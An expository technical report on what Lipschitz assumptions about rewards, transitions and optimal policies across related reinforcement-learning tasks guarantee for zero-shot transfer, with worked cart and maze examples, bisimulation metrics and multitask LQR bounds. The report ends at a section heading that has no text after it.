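# Smoothness across tasks in reinforcement learning: what Lipschitz assumptions on rewards, transitions and optimal policies guarantee for transfer

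## Tasks as points in a space, and the three smoothness assumptions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Textbooks deal with one task at a time, but real tasks tend to come in families. For example, a robot crosses floors of different slipperiness, and a clinic treats patients who respond differently to the same drug. Training from scratch on every task takes a lot of data and computation, so researchers try to transfer what a program learned on some tasks to others. This can work if a slightly different floor requires only slightly different behaviour, or at least makes the old behaviour only slightly worse. Lipschitz conditions make this idea precise by limiting how fast one quantity can change as another changes.

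### A cart on a track

A cart on a straight track has a motor that can push it left, push it right or do nothing. Its state is its position $x$ and velocity $v$, and its action is the push $u$. In each time step the cart moves, friction removes a fraction $c$ of its velocity, and the push adds $u$, so the new velocity is $(1-c)v+u$. The cart earns one point for every step it spends on a marked stretch of track.

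These pieces make up a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (for this cart, one outcome is certain), a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

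A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy attains from state $s$, and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ attains it from every state. In this report, a task is a whole MDP, so a change in either the reward function or the physics makes a new task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) instead defines a task by its reward function alone and treats changed physics separately.

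### From one task to a family

On a stickier track, $c$ rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The states, pushes and rewards stay the same, but the same push leaves the cart slower, so the task is new. Friction is the context here, the number or list of numbers that determines which task the cart faces. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) named and defined this kind of task family. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts, a state set and an action set shared by all the tasks, and a map from each context $c$ to an MDP with its own transition probabilities $p_c$, rewards $r_c$ and distribution over starting states.

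One could instead include friction in the state, along with position and velocity. Hallak and colleagues thought this was a poor choice. A cart on one surface never moves to another, so the enlarged MDP splits into parts with no transitions between them, and the model generalises less well.

Their definition doesn't require neighbouring contexts to produce similar tasks. Their analysis used a small, finite number of contexts, such as types of visitor to a website, and the learner had to work out which type it was dealing with. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, added a distance between contexts. In this version, the learner also receives the context before the episode begins, as a vector of measurements such as a patient's laboratory results.

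Often no such measurements exist. A person who picks up an unfamiliar bat doesn't know its weight or length, and finds out by swinging it. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) formalised this situation two years before the paper by Hallak and colleagues. In its model, each task has a parameter vector $\theta$, which is drawn from a prior distribution when the task starts and stays fixed until the next one. The learner knows when a new task has begun but has to infer $\theta$ from experience. In this original version, $\theta$ affects only the transitions, because the goal is the same in every task. Later versions relax these restrictions. For example, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the hidden parameter affect the rewards too, and lets it change during an episode.

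The cart's friction is easy to infer when the cart is moving. If its speed falls from 2.0 to 1.8 in a step without a push, friction must be 0.10. Friction can't be inferred from a cart at rest. In more complicated systems, researchers train a neural network, the encoder, to turn recent experience into a vector that represents the task, called a task embedding. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes the embedding from a sliding window of recent states and actions. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) approximates the task's reward or transition function as a weighted sum of 100 learned functions and uses the weights as the embedding.

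An embedding need not resemble the physical parameters. Xu and colleagues point out that a heavier load and a stickier track both show up as resistance to acceleration. An encoder trained on behaviour may therefore put the two tasks close together, although one differs in mass and the other in friction.

### What "Lipschitz" means

When the cart is moving at velocity 2 and gets a push of 0.5, its next velocity is 2.3 at friction 0.10 and 2.2 at friction 0.15. The next velocity changes by 0.1 when the friction changes by 0.05, a ratio of 2. Any two frictions give the same ratio at this velocity, because the next velocity is linear in the friction $c$, with slope $-v$. If the cart's speed is at most 3, the ratio is at most 3 in every state.

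That largest ratio is the Lipschitz constant. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state the general definition for a function $f$ between any two spaces that have distances $d_1$ and $d_2$:

$$K(f)=\sup_{x_1\neq x_2}\frac{d_2\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)}{d_1(x_1,x_2)}$$

The function is Lipschitz if $K(f)$ is finite. This condition is stronger than continuity. The square root is continuous at zero, but it rises by 0.1 between 0 and 0.01, a ratio of 10, and by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100. The ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so the square root is not Lipschitz.

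### The three assumptions

Let $c$ and $c'$ be two contexts, or two embeddings, and $d(c,c')$ the distance between them. The reward assumption and the transition assumption must hold for every state $s$ and action $a$:

$$|r_c(s,a)-r_{c'}(s,a)|\le L_r\,d(c,c')$$

$$D\big(p_c(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{c'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,d(c,c')$$

The policy assumption concerns the best behaviour in each task:

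$$\sup_s\,D\big(\pi^*_c(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi^*_{c'}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le L_*\,d(c,c')$$

$D$ stands for some distance between probability distributions. For transitions, Modi and colleagues add up the absolute differences in probability, while Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart the outcomes lie. (Anyone who looks up the definition in Modi and colleagues will find $L_p$ printed in the reward line too. It is a slip for $L_r$.)

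The first two assumptions are demanding because they must hold for every state and action. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of tasks whose transitions follow a square-root curve in the context. This breaks the transition assumption, but only in a state that the policy never visits, so the policy performs identically in every task. Smooth rewards and transitions are therefore sufficient for good transfer, under mild side conditions, but not necessary.

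When the context is hidden, the researcher designs an embedding of the tasks instead of using a physical property such as the track's friction. Sodhani and colleagues note that one can choose this embedding so that the Lipschitz condition always holds. The condition alone is easy to satisfy. If every pair of tasks is at distance 1, any family with rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies the reward assumption with $L_r=1$, but no task has a close neighbour to transfer from. A useful embedding needs both small constants and close neighbours. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related tension in encoders of reward functions, which must keep everything relevant about the reward while producing a space smooth enough to generalise over.

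The policy assumption holds in its strongest form, $L_*=0$, when the optimal policy is the same for every task. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of a pole that a cart has to balance, and the optimal policy was still to move left if the pole fell left.

The assumption on optimal policies does not follow from the other two. Ingebrand and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the reward at horizontal position $x$ is $cx$. If positions run from $-5$ to 5, the reward assumption holds with $L_r=5$, and the transitions do not depend on $c$. But the best policy is to go right when $c$ is positive and left when it is negative. The policies at $c=0.01$ and $c=-0.01$ therefore disagree completely, though the contexts are only 0.02 apart, and the ratio of policy difference to context distance grows without bound as the two contexts approach zero. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025)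 gives the standard proof that optimal values are Lipschitz in the reward function, with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, but also shows that the optimal policy can still jump.

### Reusing a policy and predicting one

How much that jump matters depends on what a learner does with its past training.

One kind of learner trains a policy on a source task and runs it, unchanged, on a nearby target task. The measure of success is the transfer loss, the optimal value of the target task minus the value that the old policy obtains there. If $\pi$ is optimal for the source context $c$, its loss at the target $c'$ splits into two parts:

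$$V^*_{c'}-V^{\pi}_{c'}=\big(V^*_{c'}-V^*_{c}\big)+\big(V^{\pi}_{c}-V^{\pi}_{c'}\big)$$

The first bracket is the change in the best attainable value, and the second is the change in what one fixed policy earns. Smooth rewards and transitions keep both small. The sum never compares the best policy for $c$ with the best policy for $c'$, so the policy assumption is not used.

The grid is an extreme example of this. Suppose the agent starts in the middle and moves one cell per step, with $\gamma=0.9$. A policy that heads for the correct end earns about $37|c|$ in total. A policy trained at $c=0.01$ and run at $c=-0.01$ goes the wrong way at every step, earning $-0.37$ where the best policy earns $0.37$. The loss of 0.74 is small compared with the 37 that the best policy earns at $c=1$, because the two directions are worth almost the same this close to $c=0$, where the best direction flips.

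The other kind of learner trains on many tasks and learns a function from the embedding to a policy. Given the embedding of a new task, it outputs a policy that may match none of those it saw in training. This is interpolation. Suppose the learner has reproduced the optimal policy perfectly on a training task at distance $\delta$ from the new one, and its own output changes with the embedding at a rate of at most $\hat{L}$. Its prediction can have moved by at most $\hat{L}\delta$ since the training task, and the right answer by at most $L_*\delta$, so the error is at most

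$$(\hat{L}+L_*)\,\delta$$

Without a finite $L_*$, this bound guarantees nothing, no matter how close the training task is, even with a perfect fit. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses the Lipschitz constant of the map from task to optimal controller to measure how hard it is to generalise to unseen tasks.

$L_*$ is easy to confuse with $\hat{L}$. Xu, Zhou and colleagues assume that the trained policy varies smoothly with the embedding, so their assumption is about $\hat{L}$. A designer can ensure this by constraining the network, but that does not make the optimal policy smooth, which is what $L_*$ measures. The bound also concerns matching the optimal policy, a stricter test than earning a good reward. Near $c=0$ in the grid, a predictor can hardly avoid mistakes, but they lower its reward as little as they lower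 that of the learner that reuses old policies.

Both learners perform zero-shot transfer, since neither trains any further on the target. Cho and colleagues use the same definition, under which a controller may receive the target's context as an input but its parameters stay fixed. They score transfer differently, by how much worse a controller performs on the target than on the source task, so they don't need to know the optimal value of every target. However, a controller that is equally mediocre on both tasks shows no loss under this measure.

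### Smooth across tasks, smooth across states

Much of the literature on Lipschitz conditions in reinforcement learning, including work by Asadi and colleagues, concerns smoothness across states within a single task rather than smoothness across tasks. For the cart, smoothness across states describes how the next state differs between starting velocities of 2.0 and 2.1 when friction is fixed at 0.10. Smoothness across tasks describes how the next state differs between frictions of 0.10 and 0.15 when the starting velocity is fixed at 2.0.

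Smoothness across tasks does not imply smoothness across states, or vice versa. The pole-balancing policy is the same in every task, but its action switches abruptly across states as the pole tips from one side to the other. Conversely, suppose the reward in a family of tasks is 1 in every state when friction is above 0.2 and 0 when it is below. The reward is then constant across the states of each task but jumps between tasks on either side of that threshold.

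Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli (2023), in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, state the two kinds of smoothness as separate assumptions and use both in one theorem. They need both because they measure changes in the transitions by Wasserstein distance. A change in friction may shift the cart's next state only a little, but the shifted state could still be worth far less. Their minigolf test has such a jump in value: a putt that drops scores 0, one that stops short scores −1, and one that runs past the hole scores −100. They use $L_\pi$ for smoothness of the policy across states, while Xu, Zhou and colleagues use it for smoothness across embeddings.

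Evidence on the three assumptions comes from four sources. Proofs cover every task family that meets their conditions, but their bounds can be very pessimistic for any particular family. In simulator experiments, researchers can set friction or mass exactly and measure how far from its training task a policy still works. In experiments with learned embeddings, the encoder has to learn the task space, so a failure may come from the encoder or from the task family itself. The fourth source is experiments with large network policies, such as the simulated quadcopter and the language-model agent that Slutzky and colleagues trained to imitate a teacher. There is no formula for the optimal policy in these cases, so the experimenters judge how complicated the map from task to policy is by how much worse imitation gets on tasks outside the training set.

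## How to measure the distance between two tasks

The transition assumption compares two probability distributions using a distance $D$, and the choice of $D$ affects which task families satisfy the assumption. Two tasks can be as far apart as possible under one distance and almost identical under another.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Suppose the same push from the same state moves the cart to position 1.00 in one task and 1.05 in another. Both tasks are deterministic, so each next-state distribution puts all its probability on a single point.

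Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s}|P(s)-Q(s)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The event "the cart lands at exactly 1.00" has probability 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, so the distance is 1, its maximum. It would also be 1 if the second cart landed at 1.0001 or at 50.

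Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the amount of probability that moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, then

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\lambda}\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,d(s_i,s_j)$$

where the amounts leaving each point must add up to $P$ and the amounts arriving must add up to $Q$. Here all the probability moves by 0.05, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05.

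For a cart without noise, the transition assumption fails under total variation. Even a tiny change in friction gives a distance of 1 if it alters the landing point, so the ratio of transition change to friction change has no upper limit. Under Wasserstein distance, the ratio stays bounded. Total variation is more useful when there is noise. Suppose random bumps spread each landing point evenly over a stretch 0.2 wide. Two distributions centered 0.05 apart then overlap on three quarters of their width, so the total variation distance falls to 0.25, while the Wasserstein distance is still 0.05.

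Asadi and colleagues make the same comparison with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts $c_1$ from the state and a model that uses $c_2$ instead. When the possible outcomes don't overlap, total variation is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$.

Wasserstein distance can be larger than total variation. If one task differs from another only in that the cart is 10 percentage points more likely to skid 2 metres further, total variation is 0.1 and Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

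### What a small Wasserstein distance says about value

A learner cares about where the cart lands because some positions are worth more than others. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem from the theory of optimal transport, connects Wasserstein distance to expected worth:

$$W(P,Q)=\sup_{K(f)\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big)$$

The supremum runs over all functions $f$ of the state with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The least transport cost therefore equals the largest disagreement in expectation that any such function can produce. Dividing a value function $V$ by its own Lipschitz constant $K(V)$ gives a function of this kind, so

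$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[V]-\mathbb{E}_Q[V]\big|\le K(V)\,W(P,Q)$$

If the cart's value changes by at most 4 per unit of track, landing at 1.05 instead of 1.00 changes the value by at most 0.2. But if $V$ jumps somewhere, $K(V)$ is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. The cart's reward jumps at the edge of the marked stretch. If that edge is at 1.03, the cart earns the point at only one of the two positions.

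A bound using total variation doesn't require such smoothness. The difference in expected value is at most the total variation distance times the range of $V$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10. For the cart without noise, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound is 10, which is useless because no two values in that range can differ by more than 10.

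To use Wasserstein distance, one must therefore show that the value function is smooth across states. Asadi and colleagues do this for a process with a single action. They assume that rewards change across states at a rate of at most $K_R$, and that transitions carry nearby states to states at most $\bar K$ times as far apart. If a model's transitions are wrong by at most $\Delta$ in Wasserstein distance at every step, its values are wrong by at most

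$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma\bar K}\cdot\Delta$$

The middle factor takes the place of $K(V)$. It is finite only if $\gamma\bar K<1$, so transitions must not separate nearby states faster than discounting shrinks the consequences. Even in a mild case, with $\gamma=0.9$, $K_R=\bar K=1$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the errors accumulate to a bound of 4.5.

### Replacing physical distance with behavioural distance

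The distance between two states on the track is a poor measure of how similar they are. Two neighboring points on opposite sides of the marked stretch's edge have different rewards, and two distant points may be equally good places to be. Bisimulation, which computer scientists developed to decide when two processes behave alike, does not use physical distance. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of mutually bisimilar states.

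This is an all-or-nothing test, and probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, turned the test into a distance. In the scaling that later papers use, it is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big\}$$

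Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with $d$ as the distance between states. This makes the definition of $d$ circular, so we compute it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge to its fixed point.

A small example has three states, M, A and B, and one action. In M, on the marked stretch, the cart earns 1 per step and stays there. In A and B it earns nothing. At each step, it moves to M with probability 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, and otherwise stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

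After one application, only immediate rewards count, so $d(M,B)=1$ and $d(A,B)=0$. The second application also compares where A and B lead. Both lead to M with probability 0.4, so that part doesn't need to move. Another 0.5 moves from A to B, which adds nothing because $d(A,B)$ is still 0. The remaining 0.1 moves from M to B, a distance of 1. This gives $d(A,B)=0.9\times0.1=0.09$, while $d(M,B)$ rises to 1.54. The third application gives 0.18 and 1.83, and the distances converge to 0.36 and 2.17. The optimal values of A and B are 8.18 and 7.83, which also differ by 0.36.

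In general the distance between two states is at least as large as the difference in their optimal values. The proof is by induction and uses the dual form of the Wasserstein distance. If the values of any two states after $n$ steps of planning differ by at most the $n$-th version of $d$, then the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to that distance, and the expected values of the next states differ by at most the corresponding Wasserstein distance. Discounting this bound and adding the difference in reward gives the next version of $d$. The smoothness of the value function, which had to be assumed for positions on a track, therefore follows from the definition of $d$.

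The drawback is that this distance is slow to compute. Each application requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states, which takes on the order of $|A||S|^4\log|S|$ operations for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. If distances are at most 1, computing them to within 0.01 takes 44 applications when $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 when $\gamma=0.99$. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) attributes the metrics' slow computation in practice to the transport problem, and explores approximations.

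Ferns and colleagues also tried a distance that is faster to compute. It groups exactly bisimilar states and uses total variation to compare the probabilities of reaching each group. On a 5×5 grid, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster than the Wasserstein distance. They used each distance to merge cells that lay within a chosen tolerance of each other. At high discount factors, the faster distance led to an abrupt switch from merging nothing to merging the whole grid into one cell. Cells merged gradually under the Wasserstein distance. Both methods assume finitely many states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the approach to continuous states like the cart's.

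### From two states to two tasks

The calculation in the example gives the same numbers if A belongs to one task and B to another, each with its own copy of M. *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) extended the metric to pairs of tasks in this way. The extension requires the tasks to describe their states in the same terms, to have matching actions and to give equal rewards for reaching the same goals.

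The calculation produces a table of distances between every state of one task and every state of the other. Song and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this table to a single distance between the tasks. The Hausdorff distance finds how far each state is from its nearest counterpart in the other task and takes the largest of these distances. The Kantorovich distance spreads equal weight over the states of each task and finds the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one set of weights into the other. A plain average of the table wouldn't work, because most states in a task differ from most others, so even two identical tasks would have a nonzero distance.

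Their example is a maze of four cells and a copy in which an obstacle blocks one of them. The start, the open corridor cell and the goal are at distances 10, 5 and 0 from their counterparts. The fourth cell exists only in the first maze and is at distance 20 from everything in the second. That cell alone makes the Hausdorff distance 20, but it has only a quarter of the weight in the Kantorovich distance, which is 8.75.

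In experiments on random 10×10 mazes, Song and colleagues started training on a target maze from the values learned on a source maze. The source helped less when the Kantorovich distance between the two mazes was larger. The Hausdorff distance had no such relation to performance, although the sources nearest by that measure still sped up learning. Planning from scratch took 20 rounds of updates, compared with 1 round when starting from the nearest of 100 source mazes and 11 to 15 when starting from each of the next three.

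These results support using the distance to rank source tasks, but they concern faster training on the target rather than zero-shot transfer. The value guarantee of Ferns and colleagues doesn't apply to these distances, because it requires the weight on the next-state term to be at least as large as the discount factor. The experiments used a weight of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9.

### The generalised bisimulation metric

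Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, supplied the missing theory. Their distance between a state $s$ of task 1 and a state $s'$ of task 2 uses the discount factor as the weight:

$$d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{|r_1(s,a)-r_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_{d^{1\text{-}2}}\big(p_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_2(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big\}$$

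As before, it bounds the difference in optimal value, now between $V_1^*(s)$ and $V_2^*(s')$.

Phillips had earlier (2006) joined the two tasks into one large MDP, with no transitions between the halves, and applied the ordinary metric. This also computes unneeded distances between states of the same task. For tasks of equal size, the direct definition involves a quarter as many pairs of states. But because $s$ and $s'$ come from different sets in the direct definition, the usual metric axioms don't literally apply, and Tao and colleagues proved three properties to replace them.

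One is symmetry: measuring from task 2 to task 1 gives the same number. Another is a triangle inequality that runs through a third task:

$$d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s')\le d^{1\text{-}3}(s,s'')+d^{3\text{-}2}(s'',s')$$

This lets a researcher simplify two large tasks, measure the distance between the simplified copies and add the error of each simplification.

The remaining property concerns tasks that share a state set, as all the tasks in a contextual MDP do. The distance between a state and the same state in the other task is at most

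$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\Big\{|r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)|+\frac{\gamma\bar R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(p_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_2(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\bar R$ is the largest difference between any reward in one task and any reward for the same action in the other. The proof leaves in place all the probability that the two distributions share and charges the maximum price for the rest.

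This last property connects the metric to the Lipschitz assumptions. If rewards and transitions satisfy them with constants $L_r$ and $L_p$, and $D$ is total variation, then the same state in two tasks is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma\bar R}{1-\gamma}L_p\Big)\,d(c,c')$$

apart. Neighbouring contexts therefore give behaviourally similar tasks. For the cart without noise, however, total variation is 1, and with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$ the bound on the distance comes to 90. No two states can be more than 10 apart under this metric, so the bound is empty.

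The main result for transfer concerns a policy $\pi$ from task 1 that a learner runs on task 2. A map $f$ assigns a source state to each target state, and in target state $s'$ the learner does what $\pi$ would do in $f(s')$. The worst transfer loss satisfies

$$\max_{s'}\big(V_2^*(s')-V_2^{\pi}(s')\big)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_{s'}d^{1\text{-}2}\big(f(s'),s'\big)+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_{s}\big(V_1^*(s)-V_1^{\pi}(s)\big)$$

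To derive the factors, let $M$ be the largest distance between a target state and its assigned source state, $\varepsilon$ the policy's worst loss on the source task, and $X$ its worst loss on the target task.

1. The optimal values of the two tasks differ by at most $M$.
2. On the source task, the policy falls short of the optimal value by at most $\varepsilon$.
3. What remains is the difference between what the policy earns on the two tasks. The first reward and the discounted optimal value of the next state differ by at most $M$ in total. From the next state on, the policy falls short of optimal by at most $\varepsilon$ on the source and $X$ on the target, both discounted by $\gamma$.

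Adding these gives $X\le 2M+(1+\gamma)\varepsilon+\gamma X$, and solving for $X$ gives the bound. This argument doesn't need the policy assumption, and neither does the earlier split of the transfer loss into two brackets.

At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound multiplies the distance by 20 and the policy's loss on the source task by 19. If A and B from the earlier example belong to different tasks, the bound allows a loss of 7.1, but the true loss is zero because there is only one action.

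Tao and colleagues tested their bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, with 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. It held in every trial, while Song and colleagues' measure was sometimes smaller than the actual loss. These tasks were small enough to compute everything exactly.

Estimating the distance from data is much harder. For tasks of this size, with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, Tao and colleagues' formula requires about six million samples of every state–action pair to get within 1 of the true distance with 95% confidence. Even that is too few, because the derivation applies the confidence level to each estimated probability separately rather than to all of them together. They also note that most of their bounds go to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the bounds don't cover tasks where the goal is a high long-run average reward.

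### Comparing tasks under a shared controller

In linear-quadratic control, researchers can measure differences between tasks without discounting. The next state is a linear function of the current state and control, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and the cost is quadratic in the state and control. A controller is a matrix $K$ that sets the control to $u_t=-Kx_t$. A task consists of the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the two matrices that define its cost.

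*Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR* (Stamouli, Toso and colleagues, 2025) studies a single controller for several such tasks. Training adjusts $K$ to reduce the average cost across the tasks. If changing $K$ in roughly the same direction reduces every task's cost fastest, one controller can suit them all, so the difference between two tasks' cost gradients is a natural measure of how much they conflict.

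Earlier work bounded this difference by the largest gaps between the tasks' matrices. Stamouli and colleagues computed that bound for six inverted pendulums with lengths between 0.5 and 1 and masses between 0.1 and 0.5. The bound was 2.3 million, but the shared controller's cost exceeded each task's optimum by less than 0.15.

Their alternative compares the tasks while the same controller runs both. It uses a function of the two systems' states that is never smaller than the difference between their outputs. At each step, the function loses a fraction $\lambda$ of its size and gains at most a fixed amount, so after many steps its bound approaches that amount divided by $\lambda$. The stability of the controlled systems plays the role of discounting in an MDP, with $\lambda$ in place of $1-\gamma$. On the six pendulums the new measure was below 3, and over 100 random collections of pendulums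 it was on average 99.9998% smaller than the old one.

The guarantee on excess cost is still loose. The bound is the square of the measure times a factor that depends on the starting states and the cost matrices. With the settings of the pendulum experiment, this factor is at least 1,500, so for a measure of 1 the bound is at least 1,500, ten thousand times the largest gap observed.

*Multitask LQG Control* (Toso, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances and noisy, incomplete measurements. The controller uses a record of recent measurements and controls instead of the full state. The paper also changes the formula so that the measure is zero when two tasks are identical and the controller is optimal for both. In the paper's bounds, training on more tasks reduces the noise in the estimated gradient, but the excess cost from differences between tasks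 remains even with unlimited data.

One controller was trained on 100 versions of the pole-balancing cart and tested on 50 others. Its excess cost on the new tasks stayed close to that on the training tasks throughout. But the masses and the pole length varied by only 5% either way, so every test task was close to the training tasks. The guarantee for new tasks also assumes that the learned controller will very probably keep every possible task stable, which is much of what a user would want to know.

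### What each distance requires

| Distance | What one must know | Cost | Depends on a policy? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total variation | Transition probabilities | One sum per state and action | No | Equals 1 when outcomes don't overlap |
| Largest Wasserstein distance | Transition probabilities and a distance between states | One transport problem per state and action | No | Says nothing about value if the value function jumps |
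| Generalised bisimulation metric (Tao and colleagues) | Both tasks' rewards and transitions, or many samples | One transport problem per action and cross-task pair of states, repeated until convergence | No | Counts the worst action; bounds grow as $\gamma$ nears 1 |
| Kantorovich distance between tasks (Song and colleagues) | Both tasks' rewards and transitions | As above, plus one further transport problem | No | Doesn't bound the transfer loss |
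| Shared-controller measure (Stamouli and colleagues; Toso and colleagues) | Both tasks' matrices and the controller | One convex optimisation per pair of tasks | Yes | Covers linear systems only, one controller at a time |

The maximum over actions can make a distance far too pessimistic. Suppose the cart in the earlier example also had a reverse gear that left it where it was and earned 0 in A but −5 in B. No good policy would use it, so the optimal values would still differ by 0.36. But the distance between A and B would rise to at least 5, and the bound on transfer loss to at least 100. A maximum over states has the same effect when two tasks differ only in states the policy never visits.

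One remedy is to average over the actions that a given policy takes, as Tao and colleagues do in a version of their metric. This version bounds the difference between the policy's returns on the two tasks. In the example, the distance falls back to 0.36 for a policy that never reverses. But this version bounds only one of the two parts of the transfer loss, because the optimal value of the target may depend on actions that the old policy never takes. If reversing in B earned +5 instead of −5, the old policy's return would stay the same, but it would miss most of the reward available in the new task.

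The other obstacle is the need to know both tasks in full, since a learner facing a new task usually doesn't know its transitions. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) describes measures that need less information. For example, "compliance" is the average probability that the source task would have generated the transitions and rewards observed in the target. Other measures compare only rewards, or only transitions. Some distances serve a single purpose, such as the pseudometric behind the Lipschitz RMax algorithm, an asymmetric divergence for counting training tasks, and a task metric for training encoders.

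Visús and colleagues distinguish measures based on a task's model from those based on performance, such as how much a policy from one task helps on another. Performance is the most direct evidence of similarity, but most performance measures can be computed only after training on the target task, which is too late to choose a source task. An exception is a method that estimates the benefit of each old policy while learning the new task.

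## What proofs guarantee for values and reused policies

Computing most of the distances in the previous section requires full knowledge of both tasks. A learner about to reuse a policy usually knows less, perhaps only how far the new context is from the old one and roughly how fast rewards and transitions change with the context. That is enough to bound how much the old policy can lose in the new context.

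### One policy on two neighbouring tasks

Let a fixed policy $\pi$ act in two tasks whose contexts $c$ and $c'$ are a distance $d$ apart. Rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The reward and transition assumptions hold with constants $L_r$ and $L_p$, and $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability (twice the total variation distance).

Write $V_c$ and $V_{c'}$ for the policy's values in the two tasks, and $X$ for the largest gap between them in any state. A value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate rewards differ by at most $L_r d$. For the next state, add and subtract the same term:

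$$\sum_{s'}p_c V_c-\sum_{s'}p_{c'}V_{c'}=\sum_{s'}p_c\,(V_c-V_{c'})+\sum_{s'}(p_c-p_{c'})\,V_{c'}$$

The first sum on the right is an average of gaps in value, so it is at most $X$. In the second sum, the probabilities differ by at most $L_p d$ in total and no value is larger in size than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the sum is at most $L_p d\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Putting these together,

$$X\le L_r d+\gamma\Big(X+\frac{L_p R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,d\Big)$$

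and solving for $X$ gives

$$X\le L\,d,\qquad L=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_p R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This result is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). Researchers mostly use it to compare a real task with a learner's imperfect model of that task. Here, a second task replaces the model.

The constant $L$ is large. If $L_r$, $L_p$ and $R_{\max}$ are all 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, then $L=10+90=100$, although the highest possible value is 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L$ is 10,000 and the highest possible value is 100. Nearly all of $L$ comes from the transitions. A change in rewards affects each step by at most $L_r d$, so its total discounted effect is at most $L_r d/(1-\gamma)$. A change in transitions can put the agent in a state where it does worse at every later step. Since this can happen at any step,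 the possible loss grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

If rewards are never negative, one can halve the transition term. The differences $p_c-p_{c'}$ sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from every value leaves the second sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the possible range halves the largest possible absolute value. $L$ then falls to 55 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 5,050 for $\gamma=0.99$.

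### From a fixed policy to the transfer loss

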